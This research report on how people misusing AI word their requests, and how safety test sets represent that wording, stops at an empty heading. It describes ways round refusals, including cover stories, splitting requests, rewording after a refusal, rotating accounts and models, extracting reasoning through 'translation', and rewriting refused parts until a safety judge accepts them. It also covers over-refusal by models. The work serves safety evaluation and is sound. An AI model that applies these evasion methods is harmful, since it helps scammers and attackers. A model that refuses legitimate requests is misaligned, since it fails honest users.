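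The evidence for cover stories told to the model comes from Google's cases of the contest player and the students, and from Anthropic's cases of the supposed security testers and US manufacturer. OpenAI describes many false identities, but most were meant to deceive other people, not the model. In "Silver Lining Playbook," users who were probably in China had ChatGPT write emails inviting US officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting. The emails came from Nimbus Hub Consulting, a supposed Hong Kong firm that OpenAI considered a fake corporate identity. One of the users also wanted help installing face-swapping software and said openly that they meant to use it live. They asked for simple instructions because they were a novice programmer, which may well have been true.

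OpenAI and Anthropic both report splitting, mainly for malware, and Anthropic also found it in the Yemeni missile work. But people also divide up work for reasons other than concealment. The Russian operation "Stop News" cut its video scripts into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt for a video generator. OpenAI thinks the operators intended these prompts for other companies' models. The operators probably cut up the scripts because video generators produce short clips, but the pieces would have looked the same if they had been trying to hide something.

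All three companies report templated or automated requests, in which the operator reuses fixed wording with new material or has a program send the request. OpenAI reports that people seeking remote jobs under false identities used looping scripts to produce résumés from job descriptions, lists of skills and invented personal profiles. Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for every answer.

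The styles can also combine. The user in Google's report who claimed to be playing in a contest reused that cover story for several weeks, and by then it had become a template.

Templates make it difficult to say which style is most common, because the answer depends on whether one counts messages or distinct wordings. In the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba wanted Claude's reasoning as training material for their own models. Their software added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before it answered. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, so copies of that single instruction could outnumber all the messages the scammers, hackers and propagandists typed.

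### Four ways of persisting

After a refusal, an operator can reword the request, ask for less, start again in another session or account, or try another model.

Google and Anthropic both report misusers who kept their goal but reworded their requests. The Malaysian election operators negotiated milder terms, and the manager in the Central African Republic gave a political score a neutral name. An AI lab in China did something similar on a much larger scale, sending Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the vast majority failed, but the lab took the techniques that worked and used them in a larger campaign. A safeguard that stops nearly every attempt may therefore give little protection against someone who can automate the attempts and reuse the successful ones.

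The contest player's second attempt counts as both rewording and a cover story, and it makes sense to record both.

Narrowing means asking for less than before. In OpenAI's October 2025 malware case, the operator wanted a finished tool and settled for components. A possible example from Anthropic is again the Central African Republic case, where the operator switched to anonymous sources after Claude refused to name people as militants. Narrowing can turn into splitting if the operator later asks for the remaining parts. Someone who sees only the reduced request can't tell whether the operator has given up on the rest.

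When someone moves to another session or account, the new conversation doesn't contain the earlier refusal. The best evidence that this helps comes from two cases involving Claude, the Mexican break-ins and the Iranian malware case. But a new account is weak evidence of an earlier refusal, because people also change accounts after a ban, even if the model never refused them anything. For example, "High Five," an operation linked to a marketing company in the Philippines, wrote bulk comments praising President Marcos. After OpenAI banned its accounts, the operator apparently tried several times to return.

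Operators rarely leave a record of why they changed models. One exception is the Chinese AI company Zhipu, which wanted to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities. Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Anthropic saw its employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The developers of the platform for life scientists wrote software that made such switches automatically.

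OpenAI's evidence for this is less direct. The campaign against Japan's prime minister went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, probably with another model's help. OpenAI also says that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to the people behind "A2Z," an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. That places the same actor on both companies' models, but it doesn't show that a refusal made them switch, since many operators use several models anyway.

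### What 832 banned accounts can show

Case studies can't show how common anything is. The broadest count available is the study by Guru and colleagues of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and it covers only hacking. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts.

The researchers summarized what each account had done, then matched the techniques in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the methods hackers use at each stage of an attack. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

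Malware development was the most common use, at 67.3 percent of the accounts, or 69 percent with other kinds of attack tooling included. About 65 percent disguised code or files, and about 55 percent tried to weaken a target's defenses. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used Claude for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer on a network to others. Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks rather than to direct them from inside a network.

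That balance shifted slightly in the second half of the year, when the researchers saw 8.9 percent more searching for user accounts on a target's systems and 12 percent less tool-building.

The researchers also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. It adds up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and how much damage they did or could have done. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them so they can notice someone who builds a dangerous tool without any clear intent or known victim. This should also help with cover stories, because what the model produced still counts toward the score even if a good story hides the intent.

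The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which appears to give more weight to hands-on techniques like this. To check for a similar problem with technical skill, the researchers removed it from the score, and the ranking of accounts hardly changed. They don't report the same check for individual techniques.

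The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), explaining about 7 percent of the variation. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that claimed to be doing defensive testing, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software GTG-1002 built around Claude. It let the group chain the stages of an attack together with little human help, a capability the MITRE catalog doesn't list.

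The study has other limits. It treats each account as one actor, so a person with five accounts could be counted five times. It probably misses many people who split their requests carefully. About 80 percent of the actors misused Claude Code, so the results may not describe people who only chat with a model. The figures come from one company's bans, which depend on what that company looks for.

The study records techniques rather than the wording of requests, which is its largest gap for anyone interested in phrasing. An account counts toward the 67.3 percent whether the user openly asked for a password stealer, claimed to be a tester or requested the parts one by one. The study gives no figures for cover stories, jailbreaks or refusals. It can help someone choose which hacking subjects to study, but it doesn't show how often hackers use each style of request.

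### Hiding who is asking

Many operators hide their location or identity from the AI company by using VPNs, stolen keys, rotated accounts, or resellers who route requests through their own accounts. These methods don't change the text of the request, which is usually most of the information the model has for judging it.

Anthropic describes three accounts linked to Iranian state propaganda bodies whose users took care to get around its block on access from Iran but barely hid who they were when writing to Claude. They used VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, yet in their conversations they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles. Some of their documents carried the official branding of the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of Iran's culture ministry.

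The "Silver Lining Playbook" users left subtler clues to their location. Their firm was supposedly in Hong Kong, where people typically write in Traditional Chinese characters, but the users wrote their prompts in the Simplified characters of the mainland and were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI used both details in judging where they were, but neither would have helped a model much in deciding whether to answer.

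Some operators rotate through hundreds or thousands of accounts. Zhipu went through 273 in ten days. Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 at its peak, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organization behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

Resellers can also make it unclear which model a person thought they were addressing. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic logins. Over ten days, the Chinese company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the users Claude's answers as Kimi's.

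One of those users, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user believed the request was going to a Chinese model and might have worded it more cautiously for an American one, so the request is not a reliable example of how people approach Claude.

A researcher classifying requests should record hidden access separately from any cover story. Otherwise a candid Iranian official and a hacker posing as a student would both count as "deceptive," although only the hacker lied to the model about who they were.

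### Do most misusers use jailbreaks?

In the scam, malware, influence and surveillance cases, the companies describe people asking for what they wanted, sometimes in pieces or in milder words. They don't describe anyone pasting in a jailbreak. The copied jailbreaks come from Google's early cases, where only a handful of operators tried them and failed to get past Gemini's safeguards.

How common jailbreaks are depends partly on the definition. By May 2026 Google was calling expert personas a simple kind of jailbreak, and by that definition jailbreaks would be fairly common among the hackers it describes. They would still be rare among scammers, who asked for personas to charm their targets rather than to get around a refusal.

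Distillation is the clearest exception. The labs that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning had to get past protections designed to withhold it, so they relied on tricks. One lab asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

Some criminals may also use jailbreaks without writing any. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a service sold in underground markets as an independent AI model, actually ran on jailbroken commercial models. A customer could type a plain request and leave the jailbreak to the seller. The AI company would then receive a jailbreak, even though the customer, if interviewed, would describe only a plain request.

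### Are cover stories the norm?

Cover stories are common in some kinds of hacking and unusual elsewhere. Attackers claimed to be doing authorized testing in both of the 2025 break-in campaigns run through Claude and in the Mexican case. Several groups that used Gemini also used cover stories. But Anthropic's accounts of its three main break-in cases from 2026 mention no cover stories, and neither do OpenAI's accounts of its malware cases.

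In the weapons cases, one user posed as a US manufacturer, but another openly identified as a defense intelligence writer. The biologists may have described their projects accurately. The claim that misusers lie to the model is mostly wrong for scams and influence operations, unless false identities meant for the public count as such lies.

Across all the groups, misusers seem most often to give no reason for their requests. Honest users rarely give one either, so giving no reason hides misuse better than many of the cover stories do.

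### Do refusals stop people?

Refusals sometimes stop a request, but few of the published cases describe a refusal that ended an operation. The scam cases mention no refusals, so they provide no evidence either way.

Among the hackers who used Gemini, one group abandoned a session after a jailbreak failed, while the contest player found a story that worked. The Mexican operator got past Claude's objections. The malware developer in OpenAI's report had to assemble components, which at least slowed the work.

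Refusals had more effect on influence operations when the request targeted a particular person, as when ChatGPT declined to attack the dissident known as Teacher Li. Refusals had less effect on security agencies, where one operator succeeded by prompting again and another went ahead without the model.

These cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are. Someone who asks for something harmful and leaves after being refused gives a company very little to investigate. The people who appear in threat reports are mostly those who kept going, so the reports don't show how many others gave up.

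Refusals can also reduce the quality of the help without ending the project. The bird flu researcher kept using Claude for weeks despite being confined to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got substantially less help from them than a more capable model would have provided.

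## How existing test sets word harmful requests

A test set is a fixed collection of requests, with scoring rules, that researchers use to measure how a model responds. In the best-known public test sets, most requests are openly harmful and a sentence or two long. Some real misusers write requests like these, but others ask for a translation, a bug fix or 50 tweets. A model can therefore score well on these tests and still help many of the people in the threat reports.

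### Requests that researchers wrote

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), one of the most widely used sets, contains 510 requests that would violate laws or widely held norms. Several members of the team wrote them by hand, starting from GPT-4's combined summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Of the requests, 200 are short and self-contained, modeled on older sets such as AdvBench; 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a supporting passage and 110 come with an image.

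A test writer working from a list of forbidden things tends to write requests that name them. A scam worker starts with a victim's latest message and needs a reply, so the request may not name anything forbidden. HarmBench's requests with supporting text are closer to the scam worker's. One supplies a voter's profile and asks for an email to persuade her of a false claim about ballots. A propagandist might paste in a profile too, but the instruction in this request also reveals the deception.

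The researchers tried 18 automated attack methods on 33 models and defenses. No attack worked against all of them, no defense stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, also from 2024, are similarly direct. StrongREJECT supplies harmful requests and a scoring method that other researchers have borrowed. AgentHarm gives agents openly harmful, multi-step tasks. These tasks are closer to the break-ins run through Claude, although the operators of those break-ins often described the job as something else.

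*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined how realistic the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are, and found that they rely heavily on words that make bad intent obvious, such as "steal," and on phrases about not getting caught. The sets are also repetitive. By one strict measure of similarity, more than 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to another request in the set.

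Golchin and Wetter then had a language model replace the loaded words with neutral ones and move real people and institutions into invented settings, such as a game. Across ten models, the average share of requests that got a harmful and usable answer rose from 3.86 to 87.54 percent on AdvBench, from 10.55 to 79.10 percent on HarmBench, and from 3.54 to 88.06 percent on StrongREJECT.

These results suggest that a low score on the original sets mostly shows that a model recognizes alarming words. But the rewriting changed the setting as well as the words. Moving a crime into a game is itself a disguise, and one that doesn't appear in the threat reports, so we can't tell how much the rates would have risen with milder words alone.

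Golchin and Wetter also state that even minimally capable attackers rarely use such overt language. The threat reports only partly support this. One operator asked ChatGPT directly for a keylogger, and another wanted help with a warning system whose title named Uyghurs as its target. Golchin and Wetter also assume that real attacks look different from everyday prompts, but many of the reported requests were hard to tell apart from ordinary ones.

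Blunt requests still appear in test sets. The 50 test goals in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) include one-line requests for a phishing email and for a guide to breaking into a company's network.

### One request in twenty styles

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) contains 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, plus 8,800 variants made by rewording each request in 20 ways. *SORRY-Bench* tested more than 50 models and found that the rate of harmful answers varied considerably with the style of the request. Models responded inconsistently to requests that used technical terms, uncommon dialects or less widely used languages.

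*MAGIC* (2026), which uses the set for training, lists the 20 rewordings. Six change the writing style, for example to slang or role play. Five use persuasion, four encode the text and five translate it.

Some of these match reported behavior. Hackers use technical terms, and one of the persuasion styles, misrepresentation, is close to a cover story. The encodings include Morse code, which nobody in the reported cases seems to have used. The five languages are Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Simplified Chinese and French. Chinese is a good choice, but the set lacks Russian, Persian, Spanish and Indonesian, which operators used.

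Rewording a blunt request also doesn't change what the user is asking for. The Kenyan operator's order for 50 tweets may never have included a request for disinformation, so varying the style of a blunt request can't produce that kind of wording.

### Jailbreaks from forums and real chat logs

Researchers can also collect wording instead of inventing it. "Do Anything Now" (Shen et al., 2023) gathered jailbreaks that people had written and shared. These are authentic, but a test made from them measures resistance to jailbreaks, which most of the reported misusers didn't try.

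Chat logs contain real requests of every kind. WildChat has about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and WildTeaming later used it to find jailbreak tactics that users had invented. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations, collected between April and August 2023 from two public websites where people could try out and compare models.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyzed the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They contain 1,498,473 user messages, fewer than two per conversation on average. The paper describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models and tend to begin with adversarial and explicit prompts.

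The wording in these logs is real, but much of it comes from people who wanted to see what a model would do. Someone who asks a demonstration model for a bomb recipe out of curiosity has no use for the answer and no reason to phrase the request well. The conversations also have too few messages to show much of how a scam develops over a week. The logs usually don't show who was asking, so a researcher who found a scammer's translation request would probably classify it as harmless.

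### Tests built from reported cases

Two recent test sets start from documented misuse. One of them, *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026), uses 24 campaigns, 19 of them from reports by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The campaigns include GTG-1002, GTG-2002 and ScopeCreep. In 13 of the 24, someone had directly observed the attackers using a language model. In five, the evidence that they used one was weaker, and in six, nobody had confirmed that they did.

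For each campaign, the researchers wrote a prompt that asked a model to carry out the attack, and had Claude Opus split the prompt into four to 16 parts. They changed details such as file names to make 100 versions of each campaign, which gave 25,400 parts in all. They then disguised the parts in various styles, such as a helpdesk request or a compliance audit. Each part goes to the model in a separate session.

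Another model rewrote any part that a safety judge refused, until the judge accepted it. This raised the acceptance rate from about 60 percent to nearly 100 percent within ten rounds. Because rewriting can make a request too mild to have any effect, the researchers also ran the parts in an isolated environment to check that together they still achieved the attack's goal.

A filter that reads one message at a time therefore does badly on FragBench by design. But programs that compared activity across sessions could pick out the attacks, scoring between 0.88 and 0.96 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. However, an AI model generated the harmless sessions, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that these may differ from the attacks in unmeasured ways.

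FragBench takes its tasks, but not their wording, from threat reports, which mostly don't include the original requests. It also splits up every campaign, including some whose operators reportedly worked differently. GTG-2002 relied on a file with a false support contract, and the "False Witness" scammers mainly wanted translations. FragBench left four styles out of most experiments because they performed poorly. One was a hacking-contest disguise, the approach that worked for the operator in Google's report. The two results come from different models, so they don't conflict, but they show the risk of choosing styles by how well they work on one model.

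The second set, *InfoOps Bench*, concerns propaganda. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) monitor outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extract harmful claims from about a million items a week. Each week they sample 50 new claims and ask 17 models to write something promoting each one. The requests use four wordings. The simplest asks for a social media post, while the more manipulative ones cast the model as a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. None mentions disinformation or where the claim came from.

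Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the claim at full strength or exaggerated it in 9 percent of its responses, compared with 90.7 percent for Ministral 14B. Across the models, compliance was highest for the plainest request. That fits the reported influence operations, whose members rarely gave the model a cover story.

The researchers also asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, to check whether cautious models were just avoiding politics. Haiku complied with only 70 percent of these requests, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 95 percent, but also with about 44 percent of the propaganda requests.

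The claims in this test are real and recent, so it is hard for a model to pass by memorizing answers. But the requests are simpler than the reported ones. They are all in English, and each asks for a single post rather than a batch with hashtags, character counts and an instruction to look spontaneous. An ordinary person who believed one of the claims might ask for the same post, so it isn't obvious that a model should always refuse. But Quelle and colleagues count compliance as participation in the state's campaign, whoever is asking.

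### Direct requests compared with split ones

Splitting a harmful request into parts can test how much a model's refusals depend on seeing the whole task. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They asked each question directly, and also had a weaker model split it into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers.

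Splitting questions helped most with the models that refused most often. GPT-5 gave the right answer to only 1.3 percent of direct questions, because it refused nearly everything. Splitting the questions raised that to 45.3 percent, and using a weaker model trained to split them better raised it to 50.6 percent. The same two methods raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 3 percent to 41.6 and 46 percent, respectively. o3-mini, which already answered most of the direct questions, gained only a few points.

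Guessing accounts for some of the correct answers, since the questions are multiple choice. Answering biology questions is also different from carrying out a weapons project, so these percentages don't measure how many attackers would succeed.

The researchers began with an existing set of questions about hazardous knowledge, but two Claude models answered more than 99.9 percent of them without refusing. To measure how well splitting gets around a refusal, the researchers needed questions that the models would refuse, so they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the set to sound more unsafe. Of 4,800 candidates, only 50 biology questions passed all the filters for difficulty and refusal. In contrast, the scientists in Anthropic's cases had no reason to make their requests sound worse.

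For contrast, Brown and colleagues cite press accounts of the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Among other things, he asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

*Magnet* (2026) compares the same split task when it is sent in one message, across several messages in a conversation, and across separate sessions. It assumes all the sessions come from one user ID, so it wouldn't cover someone like ScopeCreep's operator, who changed accounts after every conversation. The monitoring benchmark by Pramod and colleagues uses split tasks adapted from AgentHarm, with a median of seven requests each.

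### Claimed professions and purposes

A claim about who is asking can make a model less helpful. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added an unverifiable claim of authority to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. All four small open models tested refused more often with the claim, though the effect was much weaker in German than in French. Campbell and colleagues had found a similar effect with students who mentioned that they had permission.

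Larger and newer models may behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

Some test sets are now written to include requests with a professional cover story. *CAREBench* (2026), which covers risks to children, includes direct requests and requests framed as fiction, professional work or code. It also includes requests framed as coming from people trying to protect children, to check that a model doesn't refuse those too.

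These results seem to contradict the threat reports, where claiming to be in a contest or to have a client's permission helped hackers. One explanation is that the tests attach a claim to a single request, whereas the contest player made the claim after a refusal, when there was little to lose, and the Mexican operator combined a claim with repeated attempts and then a file of instructions. There is also a selection effect, since a hacker whose story only made the model more suspicious would be less likely to appear in a report. Settling the matter would require a test that sends the same request with and without the claim, both at the start of a conversation and after a refusal.

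### Tests that AI companies run

AI companies can read their users' conversations, so they have access to more realistic wording than outside researchers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests built from conversations that represent difficult examples in real traffic. OpenAI had introduced these tests because models were scoring close to the maximum on its earlier ones. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. Some of the conversations may resemble those in the company's threat reports, but the tests could also include difficult requests from honest users.

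Some of OpenAI's tests concern conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent. The company runs these tests with and without a system that combines warning signs from several conversations. Combined warning signs of this kind revealed many of the reported scams, though OpenAI describes using them for different harms.

OpenAI also uses automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several messages. If an attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is a much stricter standard than an average refusal rate. The attackers persist much as real operators do, but their wording may differ because OpenAI developed them through its own internal testing.

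Anthropic tests single requests, longer conversations, malicious use of Claude Code and influence campaigns that an agent runs by itself. In June 2026, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect changes in how people misuse its models, and in July it added a multi-turn set on election integrity. Both subjects feature heavily in its September threat report.

Keeping such tests private makes it harder to train a model to pass them, but outsiders must then rely on the companies' claims about how closely the wording follows real cases.

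### What the tests cover and what they miss

Public test sets cover open requests for prohibited help very well, and they cover jailbreaks more thoroughly than the threat reports justify. Since 2025 they have also covered splitting fairly well, at least for hacking and biology. Cover stories appear in several sets, usually as a sentence added to a single request.

Existing test sets rarely include harmless tasks applied to harmful text, although such tasks make up much of the reported scam work. Examples include a request to translate a message that presses a victim to borrow money and a request to polish a status report on harassing dissidents. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) notes that misuse research has focused on harmful instructions and seldom on harmful material inside an ordinary task.

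Official euphemisms are also rare in test sets. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) calls for tests with euphemistic wording, several turns and requests embedded in code. Such tests would suit the cases involving security agencies, in which operators asked for "public opinion" reports and case-management software.

None of the public test sets described here includes a file of standing instructions that an operator refines and reloads for weeks, or an influence operation's template that specifies quantities and character limits. They also lack exchanges in which an operator receives a specific objection and changes only the label objected to, as happened with the political scoring of staff in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's and OpenAI's private tests may include some of these.

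### The case for blunt requests

The main advantage of blunt requests is that they make results easier to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found that researchers before HarmBench had evaluated attacks in at least nine different ways, with little overlap. Just changing how much text a model generated could change an attack's success rate by up to 30 percent. If every researcher used a private collection of realistic conversations, nobody could tell whether one model was safer than another.

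Blunt requests also test one thing at a time. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) advises testers to imitate how people naturally use a product, but to make each prompt unambiguous and aim it at a single risk. These aims conflict when the natural wording is ambiguous. For example, a model that translates a scam message may have failed to notice the scam, or may have assumed that the user was the victim.

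Openly harmful requests are also easier to score, because almost everyone agrees that a model should refuse to help poison a water supply. For requests that honest people also make, researchers first have to decide what a good answer would be. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) asked 95 people about seven such requests, after warning them that refusing could turn away ordinary users and answering could help malicious ones. About two-thirds of them said a model had refused them something they considered legitimate.

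Simple scoring also takes little compute. The small model that scores SORRY-Bench can evaluate a full set of responses in about ten seconds on one graphics processor. But even clear-cut requests don't guarantee a reliable score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions to an AI judge, without changing their meaning, could shift the measured rate of harmful answers by more than 20 percentage points. Judges also have to read the whole response, since ChatGPT sometimes said it was refusing a surveillance request and then gave substantial help.

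Finally, tests that use blunt requests set a minimum standard that models don't always meet. Some real operators ask openly, and the Iranian malware developer occasionally succeeded that way. Newer models can also get worse at refusing such requests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in longer conversations. A test of only long, realistic conversations could have missed this difference.

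## How to build a test set from the reports

The threat reports contain too few of the operators' own words to copy a test set from them, but a researcher can build one from what the operator wanted in each case, what reason they gave and what they did after a refusal. The researcher codes the cases, turns them into harmless scenarios, writes matched versions of each scenario, scripts the messages that follow a refusal, asks experienced people whether the requests sound real, scores the conversations and keeps part of the set private.

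The "False Witness" operation is a convenient example because it involves no hazardous knowledge. The scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to an earlier scam, and mostly used ChatGPT to translate their messages.

### Coding the cases

Coding means recording the same features of every case in fixed categories. Each row should cover one type of request, not a whole operation. False Witness would need several rows, including one for its advertisements and one for the forged bar association card. The table shows the row for messages that ask a victim for a fee.

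| Feature | What the coders record | False Witness, fee messages |
|---|---|---|
| Harm area | One of seven subjects, such as scams or surveillance | Scams |
| Request style | Plain, cover story, split or templated; several may apply | Plain |
| Stated purpose | The reason the operator gave the model | None reported |
| Language | Language of the instruction and of the text wanted | Instruction not reported; some replies in American English |
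| Position in the operation | For scams: ping, zing, sting or office work | Sting |
| Reaction to refusal | Rewording, narrowing, new session or account, other model, giving up | No refusal reported |
| Grade of evidence | Quotation, paraphrase or company's inference | Paraphrase, with a few quoted words |

The harm areas are the seven in Anthropic's September 2026 report. The positions are OpenAI's stages of a scam plus office work, so other harm areas need their own lists. "Stated purpose" covers only what the operator told the model. The scammers' claim to be lawyers doesn't count as a cover story because they made it to victims.

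Every feature needs a "not reported" option. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question forces a model to name a problem in every conversation, the results will overstate how often things go wrong. A human coder who had to choose a reaction to refusal for False Witness would likewise have to make one up.

Two people should code each row without seeing each other's answers, and their agreement should then be compared with what chance would produce. One common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 40 requests included a cover story. Each says yes to eight, and they disagree on four, or 10 percent. If each had said yes to a fifth of the requests at random, they would disagree on about 32 percent (2 × 0.2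 × 0.8). Alpha is therefore about 1 − 0.10/0.32, or 0.69.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to biology research, cites 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement of 90 percent only just passes in this example, because most of the answers were "no" and the coders would often have agreed by chance. If a feature scores lower, the coders should rewrite its definition and code that column again.

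### Harmless stand-ins

Next, the researcher turns each row into a scenario and replaces anything dangerous with a harmless stand-in. In the False Witness scenario, a law firm tells a client that it has recovered $8,000 and wants a 15 percent fee, or $1,200, before it releases the money. Earlier in the conversation, the firm promised to charge nothing until the client had the money back. The real scammers made a similar promise, and the contradiction is a sign of fraud that a model could detect. The firm, the client and the payment details are all invented, so a translation would not help anyone steal money.

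A stand-in works best when the request doesn't reveal what makes it harmless. For example, nothing in the request shows that the payment details lead nowhere. If the client were a character in a game, the request would show that the client was fictional, and a model might reasonably help. Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests had this problem.

Agents need a different kind of stand-in because they act as well as write. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. A human reviewer approved every action, and the researchers intercepted the final harmful one but recorded it. This method shows how far an agent would have gone on a live system, but it takes too much human time for a large test.

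Dangerous biology scenarios may have no safe stand-in, because the model's answer is itself the hazard. A public test set should leave those scenarios out, and companies or governments should test them privately.

The choice of scenarios also depends on what counts as help. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* sets three criteria for a task: weak models can't do it, strong and safe models refuse it, and a strong model that never refuses can do it. These criteria select tasks where a leading model would give an attacker a capability they lack. But they would exclude the False Witness requests, because weaker models can translate a letter and strong ones seldom seem to refuse. A test set meant to reflect the reports still has to include such tasks, because the scammers asked for them.

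### Matched versions and benign twins

The researcher then writes several versions of each scenario that differ in only one respect. The False Witness letter could appear in five:

- In the plain version, the user pastes in the letter and asks for American English in a lawyer's tone.
- The cover story version adds that the user is a paralegal at the firm. No published scam case includes such a claim, so the researcher should mark this version as constructed.
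- The split version spreads the letter over three sessions.
- The templated version puts the instruction in a system prompt and supplies letters to 20 clients, one after another.
- In the benign twin, the firm deducts its fee from the recovered money instead of asking for it in advance.

The benign twin keeps the lawyer, the client, the percentage and the tone. Real lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds write such letters, so a model that refuses to translate them is refusing legitimate requests.

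*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first test set devoted to wrongful refusals. It contains 250 harmless questions, in ten groups of 25, that resemble harmful ones. One group uses words with two meanings, as when a programmer wants to "kill" a running program. The set also includes 200 harmful counterparts, written by changing as little as possible, such as replacing the program with a person. A model that refused everything would get all the harmful questions right and all the harmless ones wrong.

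Two people labeled each answer as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent and partly refused 2 percent. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were reacting too strongly to particular words.

Newer models mostly do well on XSTest but can still refuse many reasonable requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave XSTest's harmless questions to six models, which refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of them. The same models refused 15.2 to 45.2 percent of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests.

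Later test sets use prompts that are harder to tell apart by vocabulary. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a request for a factual explanation with a request for persuasion about the same event or institution. RefusalBench has 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. Within each set, the task stays the same, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. Weidener and colleagues checked that the three groups of prompts had similar lengths and that no group had its own technical words. A researcher should run the same checks on twins, since a model could otherwise learn, for example, that the longer letter is the honest one.

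*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the idea to conversations, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. Conversations suit scam-related tests better than single questions do, because a cautious model might translate an honest lawyer's first few letters and then refuse when money comes up.

Some misuse requests and their benign twins have to be identical, as when a victim pastes in the False Witness letter and asks for the same translation as the scammer. Such a pair can't measure a model's judgment, but it shows what a legitimate user loses when the model refuses. The researcher should include these pairs but report them separately.

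Benign twins also show whether a model can do the task. *Lumen-bench* (2026) pairs 11 harmless jobs for agents, such as paying an authorized invoice, with 11 harmful ones, such as requesting a bribe. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Haiku 4.5 took any of the harmful actions. But Gemini completed all 110 of its harmless runs, while Haiku completed only 61, so Haiku may have avoided some of the harmful actions because of confusion or general caution.

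### After a refusal

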